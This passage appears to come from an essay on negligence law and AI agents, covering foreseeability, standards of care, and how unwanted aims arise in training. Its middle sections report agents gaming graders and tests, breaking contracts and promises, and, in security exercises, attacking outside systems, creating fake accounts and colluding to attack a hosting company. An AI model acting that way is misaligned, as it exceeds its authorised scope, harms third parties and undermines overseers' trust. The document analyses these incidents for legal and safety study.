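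Some companies would not know how to comply. A robot's owner often lacks the skill, and sometimes the legal right, to change its software. Even the developer may be unable to remove something the system has learned from data, and retraining it on different data can have unpredictable results.

An order to "act reasonably" doesn't have to list every case. Most of tort law consists of standards like this one, and Lemley and Casey think this makes sense because standards let a court decide after it knows the facts. A jury that hears about the yellow line will also hear about the child. But the car has to act before any jury meets. If its engineers have to put a number on each harm, they must predict how jurors would value it, which scholars find difficult even in cases with human defendants. The numbers could also count against the company, because jurors have reacted with horror to internal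 memos that weighed human lives against costs.

A standard is therefore more useful for judging engineers afterwards than for telling them what to build. Negligence law already works this way. Nobody has to write a complete list of duties for AI companies, but the companies have to guess what a jury will later consider careful.

### Whether language models already know the unwritten terms

Much of this argument assumes a machine that cannot understand ordinary language. Lemley and Casey wrote in 2019 that machines lack common sense and follow their instructions, "no more, no less". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress in AI has undermined this assumption. Language models can read laws and reason about them without anyone translating the laws into code. If someone described the room with the vase to a current model, it would almost certainly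 say that the robot should go round the vase.

Arbel and Hoffman tested a similar ability by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking readers to predict it from the rest of the text. The researchers could check each prediction against what the parties had signed, which is rarely possible in arguments about unwritten terms. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. Similarly, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models outperformed nearly all individual humans at predicting social norms.

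These results answer a good part of the older argument, though they are weaker for unusual expectations. Arbel and Hoffman's models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models were right only about 60% of the time, which was still better than any group of humans. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases the finding in its title on ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. A model may correctly infer that people generally dislike broken vases, but not that a particular vase is sacred.

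A more serious problem is that a system can understand a term and still not act on it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made this distinction in 2018. Their robot would need both to predict which acts a community condemns and to count that condemnation against an act when choosing what to do. People start to do both as small children, partly through shame and guilt. Training on human writing has given language models much of the ability to predict condemnation. Whether they act on their predictions depends largely on what later training rewarded.

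O'Keefe and colleagues accept this point, though they are optimistic about what models can understand. They warn that AI agents may not follow the law by default, because no current training method guarantees that an agent will do what its developer intends. Even an agent that did exactly what its user intended could break the law, since some users want to break it.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, measured how often agents meet expectations that users leave unstated. They tested 16 models on 205 simulated everyday tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space but does not say to spare active projects or files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in only 48.3% of the tasks. This score probably understates how well agents do in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded any task that all the leading models passed,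 and models have improved since. The score also does not distinguish an agent that missed an expectation from one that recognised it and went ahead anyway.

When agents have negotiated a contract's terms themselves, ignorance is a less likely explanation for breaking them. Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several simulated weeks. Agents whose partners kept their side of the deal broke the contract in 16% to 90% of episodes. They did so for extra profit, even when the terms were easy to meet. When the researchers told the agents not to break contracts, or added incentives like those institutions provide, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned much less.

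If a plain instruction can make this much difference, a deployer may struggle to explain leaving it out. But even at a rate of 2.8%, an agent would break about one contract in 36.

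## Aims that arise in training

When an AI agent breaks a rule that it can state correctly, there are three common explanations. The objective may have been wrong, so training rewarded the bad behaviour. The objective may have been right, but the system learned a different aim that scored just as well in training. Or the system may have formed a sub-goal during a task, as a step towards something a person asked for. Saying that the system "went rogue" does not distinguish between these explanations, which makes it harder to assign fault because each traces back to a different human decision.

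### Telling the three apart

A wrong objective gives a high score to something its designers did not want, as with the boat that circled the same targets and the drone that left its circle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more recent example. An agent in training had to recreate a software package. It used a flaw in the testing interface to reach the original package, copied it and received a high reward. The test for a wrong objective is whether the system's unwanted behaviour scores well under the scoring rule as written.

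A mislearned aim is harder to notice, because it earns the same score as the right one until conditions change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls two well-known cases. In one, a game-playing system was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, both habits earn the same reward, and training cannot separate them. Once someone moves the coin, the system runs past it and scores nothing. In the other, a program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. If the behaviour scores badly under the same scoring rule in new conditions, the rule was fine and the training examples were too narrow.

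A sub-goal is something a system pursues only because it helps with a task. A traveller looking for a taxi to the airport does not want taxis in general, and stops looking if a friend offers a lift. To test whether an AI agent is pursuing a sub-goal, one can change the task, or offer an easier way to finish it, and see whether the behaviour stops.

| Source of the aim | One-line test | Human choice to examine |
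|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Does the behaviour score well under the rule as written? | What to reward, and how hard to look for loopholes |
| Mislearned aim | Does it score badly under the same rule once conditions change? | Which situations to train and test on |
| Sub-goal | Does it stop when the task changes or becomes easier? | What task to set, what access to give, and when the agent may stop |

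Suppose again that the agent in Abungu's house lit the stove to keep the place warm. If the developer's reward function measured only room temperature, lighting the stove scored well, and a court would examine how the developer chose that measure. If the function penalised fires, but nothing flammable stood near a stove in the training houses, the model could have learned to use stoves as ordinary heaters. The court would then examine the choice of training houses. If the boiler broke down and the agent lit the stove because it was the only heat left, the court would ask why someone had connected the stove and whether the agent had any way to report a failure and stop.

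An emergent goal is an aim that nobody specified but that a system's behaviour consistently shows. A mislearned aim usually qualifies. A habit of forming the same sub-goal in many different tasks would also qualify, but a sub-goal that appears in a single task does not. The categories can overlap, since a system that is repeatedly rewarded in training for exploiting a loophole may develop a lasting aim.

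### Learning to please the grader

Researchers worry more about another mislearned aim than about the coin. A model could learn to do whatever it predicts the grader (the program or model that scores its attempts) will reward, instead of what its developers want. The two aims produce identical behavior as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, found a way to test whether a model follows its developers or its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences, then gave both copies the same task. The first set of documents should make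 a model more honest if it follows its developers and less honest if it follows the grader.

The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with another party's. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that did what the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please its users.

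The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in one training run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Changing the grader described in the documents therefore changed the late version's rate of broken promises by 78 percentage points, and the early version's by only 16. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

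The researchers also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. This makes it less likely that the grader's influence grew simply because later versions were better at absorbing documents.

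*Measuring Reward-Seeking* also connects this aim to wrong objectives. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two other models on coding tasks whose scoring let them cheat by editing the tests. The grader's average influence on a simple style choice was 86 points in one of them, compared with 33 in the same model without that training, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a particular trick.

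This is good evidence that training can produce such an aim, but weaker evidence about how common it is in products, because it comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model. The method is also imperfect. When the researchers deliberately trained a model to please users, their measure still showed it leaning slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

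An engineer can fix the coin problem by moving the coin around during training, so that running right no longer reliably earns a reward. This kind of fix does not work on a model that has learned to predict its grader, because every score comes from a grader and accurate predictions keep earning high scores. This matters for fault because a developer defending a negligence claim might offer those scores as proof of care, even though they would be the same whichever aim the model had learned.

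### Exercises that reached real systems

Developers test how well a model can break into computers through exercises in which it must find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, in a practice network. Testers often switch off the safeguards that released products have, so that they can measure the most the model can do. In 2026, models in several of these exercises entered systems belonging to outsiders.

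In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four tests in which the prompts said the machines had no internet access, although they did. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed or forbidden to attack. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to hack a fictional company, and it uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, all of them probably run by security firms that scan new uploads. The model then used login details leaked by one of these systems to enter a real firm's database. Earlier, it had looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an account. When that failed, it registered another way. Nobody had rewarded it for owning phone numbers, so getting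 one was a sub-goal.

The other three cases differed in how the models treated signs that a target was real. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically. It searched for the machine, broke into unrelated systems, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

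The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. The main difference, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

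The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running its agents on 898 security tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared service, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their account. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the account notes it.

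The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scorer, rather than to get the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but had read that the scorer would also check how an agent found its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

All three sources of unwanted aims seem to have played a part. The attack earned no extra points, so the exercise's scoring rule cannot explain it. But OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that reinforced it, which suggests a wrong objective in training. The agents' long efforts to satisfy a scorer that did not exist look like a mislearned aim of the kind Højmark and colleagues measured. The agents sought passwords and access to servers as sub-goals. An investigator would therefore have to examine how OpenAI scored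 its training tasks, what it tested for afterwards, and why it gave the agents tasks with no known solution and no safe way to give up.

### How much the test conditions explain

A sceptic can explain much of this without mentioning aims, by pointing out that people told the models to hack something, removed the safeguards and left a route to the internet. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees OpenAI's incident as more about containment than about an attacker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports the view that neither company's incident would have happened without prompting. Cyber Daily reports that AISI said it had configured its tasks wrongly and left them without an apparent solution. AISI also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because "it was not clear that such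 instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend).

The sceptics are right about factual cause. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

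Another version of the sceptical view is that the models mistook the real internet for part of a simulation and carried on with the exercise. Anthropic said something similar in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that interpretation in September after running replays, in which researchers take the record of a run up to a chosen point, change something and let the model continue. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought it was in a simulation, evidence that its surroundings were real should have stopped it.

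| What Anthropic changed in the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the system was real | At one point, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before (around 45%) |
| Stated outright that the machine was on the public internet | Never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
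| Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the next step | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Added the same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% |

An honest mistake doesn't explain why signs that the systems were real changed what the model wrote but barely affected what it did. The model could recognise such signs. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident clearly treated about 1% of it that way. But the outright statement did stop the original attack, which gives the sceptics some support.

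The model's behaviour in AISI's experiments, which used simulated copies of AISI's own test, is harder to explain as a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often called its targets simulated on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

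The explanation fits some other models better. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model's results were more mixed. When Anthropic replayed its run from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model lost its target, adding an instruction that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, which someone could have written before the test. With that instruction, the model gave up within four steps every time.

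Replays also have weaknesses. The edited record often already contains harmful steps, and a model may simply continue the pattern. Other models simulated some of the computers' responses and graded many of the results. Anthropic was studying its own product, although it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

### What a "goal" is here

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" drove incidents like these and how training and deployment produced them. The word is in quotation marks, which leaves open what a motive would be in a language model.

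A system's goal could be a summary of its behaviour. Someone who says that a chess program wants to protect its queen can predict many of its moves without knowing its code. In this sense, the late version of o3 had the goal of satisfying its grader, at least on the tasks in the experiment, because that description predicted how new information about the grader would change its behaviour. It would have predicted the early version's behaviour much less well.

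A goal could also be a pattern in the model's computations that produces the behaviour and whose removal would change it. There is less evidence for goals of this sort. Højmark and colleagues cite work on Claude Fable 5 in which the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell when researchers pushed against its internal representation of graders. To study the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the tool produced text suggesting that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

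The word "wanted" may also be a figure of speech, as when someone says that a printer hates them. "The agents wanted to harm Hugging Face" is probably an example. If it were literally true, the agents would have carried on after learning how the scorer worked, and nothing in the investigation supports that.

Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, but it describes two tendencies that an investigator looking only for a secret goal would miss. One is recklessness, a readiness to keep working on a task even when that could do harm. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The results with the scope reminder fit this account, since the reminder lost much of its effect after the model had taken only a few more steps.

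A negligence court could usually rely on the behavioural sense of "goal". To decide whether a developer should have found a tendency before release, the court needs to know whether the tendency was stable enough for reasonable testing to reveal it, but not what inner cause produced it. Knowing the inner cause would be more useful for predicting what a model will do in untested conditions.

### Whether developers can train better aims in

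Anthropic has some evidence of progress. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the comparison may not apply to real systems. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, and its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of those checks included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build tests that show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

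How far such training carries over seems to depend on what it teaches. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

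Højmark and colleagues suggest one reason training on such cases might not carry over. If a model already tracks its grader, further training may teach it what the grader rewards in a particular setting without changing its underlying aim. They cite earlier research in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. A developer that responded to one of these incidents by training on near-copies of it could then pass its own test without having fixed much of the underlying problem.

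## Foreseeability and how the harm is described

When an agent does something that nobody asked for, its developer will often tell a court that nobody could have predicted it. The strength of this defence depends on what the developer had to predict. Almost anyone can foresee that an agent with control of a stove might start a fire, but probably no one could foresee the exact series of inferences that led it to switch the stove on one night. To decide whether a harm was foreseeable, a court therefore has to choose how specifically to describe it. The injured person's lawyer will argue for a broad description, and the developer's lawyer will argue for one that is as detailed as possible.

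### Who decides, and how specifically

The question of foreseeability changes between duty, breach and proximate cause, and so may the person who answers it.

| Element | Who decides | The question | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Could this conduct foreseeably harm someone like the plaintiff? | Varies by state, from a broad category to the details of the case |
| Breach | Usually a jury | Would a reasonable person have foreseen enough risk to take more care? | The range of risks, not the exact injury |
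| Proximate cause | Usually a jury | Was this injury of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk? | The kind of injury, and often who suffered it and roughly how |

Because duty is a question of law, a judge can dismiss a case on this point before a jury hears any evidence. States differ widely, according to Abungu. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, partly because it depends heavily on the facts, which juries decide. Most other states still consider it. In a 2011 survey of US courts, the law professor Jonathan Cardi found that most looked closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others asked whether the injury belonged to a class of risks that the defendant had created, which often led them back to the details. Only a handful consistently asked whether the conduct had created some broad range of risk.

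At the breach stage, the jury considers what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated at the time. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because each exposed others to the same range of dangers, but the second will owe far more in damages.

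The actual injury matters more at the proximate cause stage, where Connecticut's Supreme Court has asked whether it "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A plaintiff can lose at this stage if the type of injury, the sequence of events or the person hurt was too unexpected. But courts can accept an unusual sequence. Abungu cites one case in which a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The courts held that both harms were foreseeable.

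### Cases about the person hurt and the kind of harm

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), railway guards helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was. Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought that everyone owes a duty to the public at large, and that a jury should consider foreseeability as part of proximate cause. The states' approaches to duty still differ along these lines.

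*Palsgraf* concerned whether the person hurt was a foreseeable victim. With a home agent, this will rarely be in dispute, since the resident is the most obvious person at risk. Lawyers are more likely to argue about whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and the best-known cases on this come from Australia and Britain. They do not bind US courts, but they show how much a ruling can depend on the way the harm is described.

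In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged it. The trial judge found that the shipping company could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. It was foreseeable that the oil would foul slipways, and under an older English rule that would have been enough to make the company pay for the fire too. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in 1961. It held the company responsible only for the kind of damage a reasonable person would have foreseen, and it treated fire as a different kind from fouling.

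The owner of two ships that burned in the same fire also sued, and won in 1966. The evidence in this case showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. A reasonable person would not have ignored that risk, since stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The courts reached different conclusions about whether the same fire was foreseeable because they heard different evidence.

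In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps inside, and it fell down the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. Anyone could expect a child to burn himself with a paraffin lamp, though nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that the harm was of a foreseeable kind even though it came about in an unforeseeable way.

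The English Court of Appeal soon reached the opposite result on similar facts, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964). A worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten liquid. Nobody then knew that the heat would make the cover react chemically. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. His lawyers argued that burns from a splash were foreseeable and that an eruption was only a variation on a splash. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

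In both cases, the injured person was burned by a heat source known to be dangerous. The judges in *Hughes* described the harm as burning, while those in *Doughty* included how the burning happened. The best defence of *Doughty* is that the only known reason to be careful with the cover was the danger of a splash, and no splash hurt anyone. But a court that preferred the broader description could have decided *Doughty* the other way.

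In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), the result depended on how the courts described the risk. A council had left a rotten boat lying near a block of flats. Two teenage boys propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought that the council could foresee a child falling through the rotten planks, but not this accident. The House of Lords described the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and the injured boy won. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, warned against underestimating children's ingenuity in finding unexpected ways to hurt themselves. That reasoning fits AI agents fairly well, because a developer who knows that its agent tends to find unexpected ways to pursue its goals has a weak argument that it could not foresee a particular one.

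### Tying the description to the careless act

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, removes some of this difficulty by limiting liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Kowert, 2017, *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*). A court that follows it first asks why the conduct was careless, and then whether the risk of this harm was one of the reasons. In one of the Institute's examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone. He is not liable for the broken toe, because an unloaded gun would have broken it just as easily.

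New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), as Kowert recounts. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid, and he caught fire. The worker sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. The court left foreseeability to the jury and said a plaintiff need not show that anyone could have foreseen exactly how the accident would happen. Nobody could have predicted the missed medication or the container, but the danger of a car entering the site was an obvious reason to put up a barrier.

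### One fire at four levels of description

Abungu does not say why the home agent switched on the stove. Suppose again that the resident had told it to keep the kitchen warm, and that it used the stove when the heating failed. A tea towel next to the stove caught fire, and the resident suffered burns. Lawyers could describe this event in at least four ways.

| Description | Was it foreseeable to the developer? |
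|---|---|
| "A fire" | Yes. Stoves start fires |
| "A fire from an appliance under software control" | Yes. A fault or a mistaken command can switch on a stove when nobody is watching |
| "A fire from an agent pursuing a temperature target" | Arguable. It depends on what developers knew about agents finding unplanned means |
| "A fire from this chain of inferences" | No. Nobody could list every such chain in advance |

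The answer changes from yes to no somewhere in the last two rows, although the fire is the same. Juries could reasonably disagree about the agent pursuing a temperature target. The developer could say that no agent had ever used a stove this way during testing. The resident could reply that researchers had warned for years that systems reach their targets in unplanned ways, and that the robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper breaks a vase for much the same reason. How much of that research a developer should have known is a question about reasonable care.

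Most of the cases favour one of the two broader descriptions. In *Hughes* and *Derdiarian*, the injured person did not have to show that anyone could have predicted the sequence of events. *Doughty* is more helpful to the developer, but the comparison is weak. The cover in that case did something nobody knew it could do, whereas the stove got hot and set fire to something next to it, which is a known danger of stoves. Only the agent's reason for using the stove was new. Similarly, Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that AI does harm through its applications, not by itself.

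How specifically the harm is described also affects whether the developer seems careless. Suppose its agents run 100,000 homes, and that for $200,000 a year it could make them ask a resident before switching on a stove. Without this check, the agents cause four stove fires a year in various ways, each doing $500,000 of harm. If the check would prevent all four, it would avoid $2 million of harm a year, so leaving it out is careless. But a fire that follows this exact chain of inferences might happen only once in 50 years, for an average of $10,000 of harm a year, and the check looks like a waste of money if only that harm is counted.

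Comparing the cost with $10,000 is a mistake, because the same $200,000 prevents all the fires. Kowert describes two approaches to proximate cause that differ on this point. Under the "array-of-risks" approach, the harm only has to be among the risks that made the conduct careless. The kitchen fire is one of the fires counted in the $2 million, so the resident wins. Under the "refocused-breach" approach, this harm alone must be enough to make the conduct careless. The resident would then win if the court described the harm as "a fire" but lose if it described the chain of inferences. Kowert says US courts are moving towards the array-of-risks approach, which makes the choice of description less important.

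The broadest description, "a fire," does not help a jury decide what the developer should have done, because fire is a foreseeable result of selling anything that gets hot. "A fire from an appliance under software control" is more useful because it points to a precaution, such as asking the resident first.

### Whether emergent behaviour defeats foreseeability

Some scholars doubt that negligence law can cope with autonomous machines. Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, argued that traditional theories of liability, which depend on foreseeability, are probably insufficient to hold companies liable for autonomous robots. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) summarise the reasoning in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, these robots interact in complex ways with unpredictable surroundings, so neither their actions nor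 the resulting harms are foreseeable in the sense the law requires. Karnow did not consider the drones of the time autonomous, so the argument concerned future machines. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think that some AI systems already fail this foreseeability test. They also report other writers' concern that emergent behaviour may cause whole categories of harm that nobody could foresee.

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), accepts that it is normally enough to foresee the type of harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons nobody can explain, the injuries are still foreseeable. But a sufficiently capable learning system could cause almost any type of harm. A court that described harm broadly would then find every harm foreseeable, and developers would have to pay for harms they could not have avoided. If the court required more specific foresight, much of tort law might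 not apply to developers. On this view, deciding how specifically to describe the harm is partly a value judgement, and existing law is poorly suited to it.

Part of this argument follows from Rachum-Twaig's definition of "AI", which covers only programs that act in ways humans cannot explain or foresee. Rachum-Twaig admits that this may not describe the systems of the time. The article's examples also weaken the argument, because anyone who can list such harms has foreseen them, at least in general terms. In one example, a personal assistant gives a user's medical or financial details to a third party, and in another, a security robot mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks them in the house.

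Herbosch argues that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, and that for current AI systems it usually is. They do specific tasks, so their likely failures are easy to identify. A diagnostic tool will sometimes misread a scan, and a self-driving car will sometimes crash. A company that relies on a system it knows to be imperfect is taking a risk, and courts have long experience of deciding whether a risk was reasonable. Gabriel Weil, who also argues for strict liability, takes a similar view of proximate cause. Abungu reports that Weil wants judges to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Kowert expects courts to take this approach, and thinks that after *Derdiarian* a developer will gain little by saying that it did not know exactly how its software would react.

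Herbosch concedes that the argument may fail for future systems with more general abilities. An agent that can do many unrelated tasks can fail in ways that have little in common. The concession matters more now than it did in 2025, because the agent at Andon Market already does several kinds of work and OpenAI's agents went from a security exercise to attacking an outside company.

The range of injuries is narrower than the range of tasks, because agents mostly hurt people through things that were already dangerous, such as stoves, vehicles and medicines, and these cause familiar injuries such as burns, fractures and poisonings. The kind of physical injury is therefore probably predictable, contrary to what the sceptics claim, although they are probably right that nobody can predict how it will happen. They have a better case for losses that spread through markets or other people's software,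 where it may be unclear in advance what the loss will be or who will suffer it.

### Whether developers choose to be unable to predict

Abungu agrees with Herbosch and Weil that unpredictability should not excuse a developer, but thinks they have not fully explained why courts should make the test easier for plaintiffs. Abungu's explanation is that developers choose unpredictability. Engineers define a problem by its inputs and outputs and leave out the rest. In an example from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and does not consider where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify an objective and let training find the means. They pass over simpler models, such as decision trees, and choose reinforcement learning when they could fix more of the system's decisions in advance. Abungu argues that they should not then be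 able to use the unpredictability they built in as a defense.

Where judges now examine the details when deciding duty, as in New York, Abungu's proposed reform would have them accept one broad category of harm: any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent the defendant developed. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow policy reasons to defeat it. Under the reform, only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, would be enough. Oregon's courts in effect presume foreseeability already, so nothing would change there. Juries everywhere would still decide breach and proximate cause on the facts.

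In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue at the outset that nobody could have anticipated how the agent's planning would interact with this hospital's data. If the judge agreed, no jury would hear how the developer had tested the agent. Under the proposal, the death would fall within the category and the case would continue. The developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

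The claim that opacity is a choice is true for some tasks but not others. To keep a kitchen at 20 degrees, a developer can choose between a learning system and a thermostat, which is easy to predict. But nobody knows how to build a decision tree that follows open-ended requests in ordinary language, so for that work developers have to choose between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is intrinsic to these systems, and answers that more thoughtful design could significantly reduce it. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying opacity is a choice, and a plaintiff would still have to show what the better design was.

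Developers have much more choice about what the model can control, when it has to ask a person, and how long to test it. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, because it often differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Foreseeability therefore depends largely on how diligently developers study their own systems, which they currently have little incentive to do. That diligence is a stronger basis for responsibility than the choice of a neural network. If courts considered only what a developer actually foresaw, the developer could improve its defence by testing less.

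Even where developers do choose opacity, that choice does not by itself justify relaxing the test. People often choose risky designs, and negligence law penalises only the unreasonable ones. Faster cars kill more people, but the American Law Institute, quoted by Rachum-Twaig, says that society would not benefit from cars with a top speed of 20 miles an hour. Abungu admits that the risks of opacity are inseparable from the benefits, and so would not make plaintiffs trace an injury to a particular design choice. But without that link, the choice shows only that the developer helped to create the risk.

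Abungu's argument about evidence is better. US courts have sometimes moved the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made the facts hard to prove. A developer that cannot explain why its agent acted as it did should not win just because the plaintiff cannot explain it either, especially before the plaintiff has seen the developer's records. This is a good reason to use a broad category of harm at the duty stage, and it applies whether or not the developer could have avoided the opacity.

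The reform's likely effect is less clear. Abungu thinks plaintiffs face their worst obstacles at the duty stage. Rachum-Twaig expects courts to recognise a duty quite readily, even for users, and thinks breach will be harder to establish. If Rachum-Twaig is right, many claims would pass the duty stage without any reform and then fail on breach. The reform would matter only for physical injuries, and would matter most in states where judges look closely at the facts when deciding duty. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend the duty to some economic and emotional injuries when a large general-purpose model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

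### Whether a broad description makes the test empty

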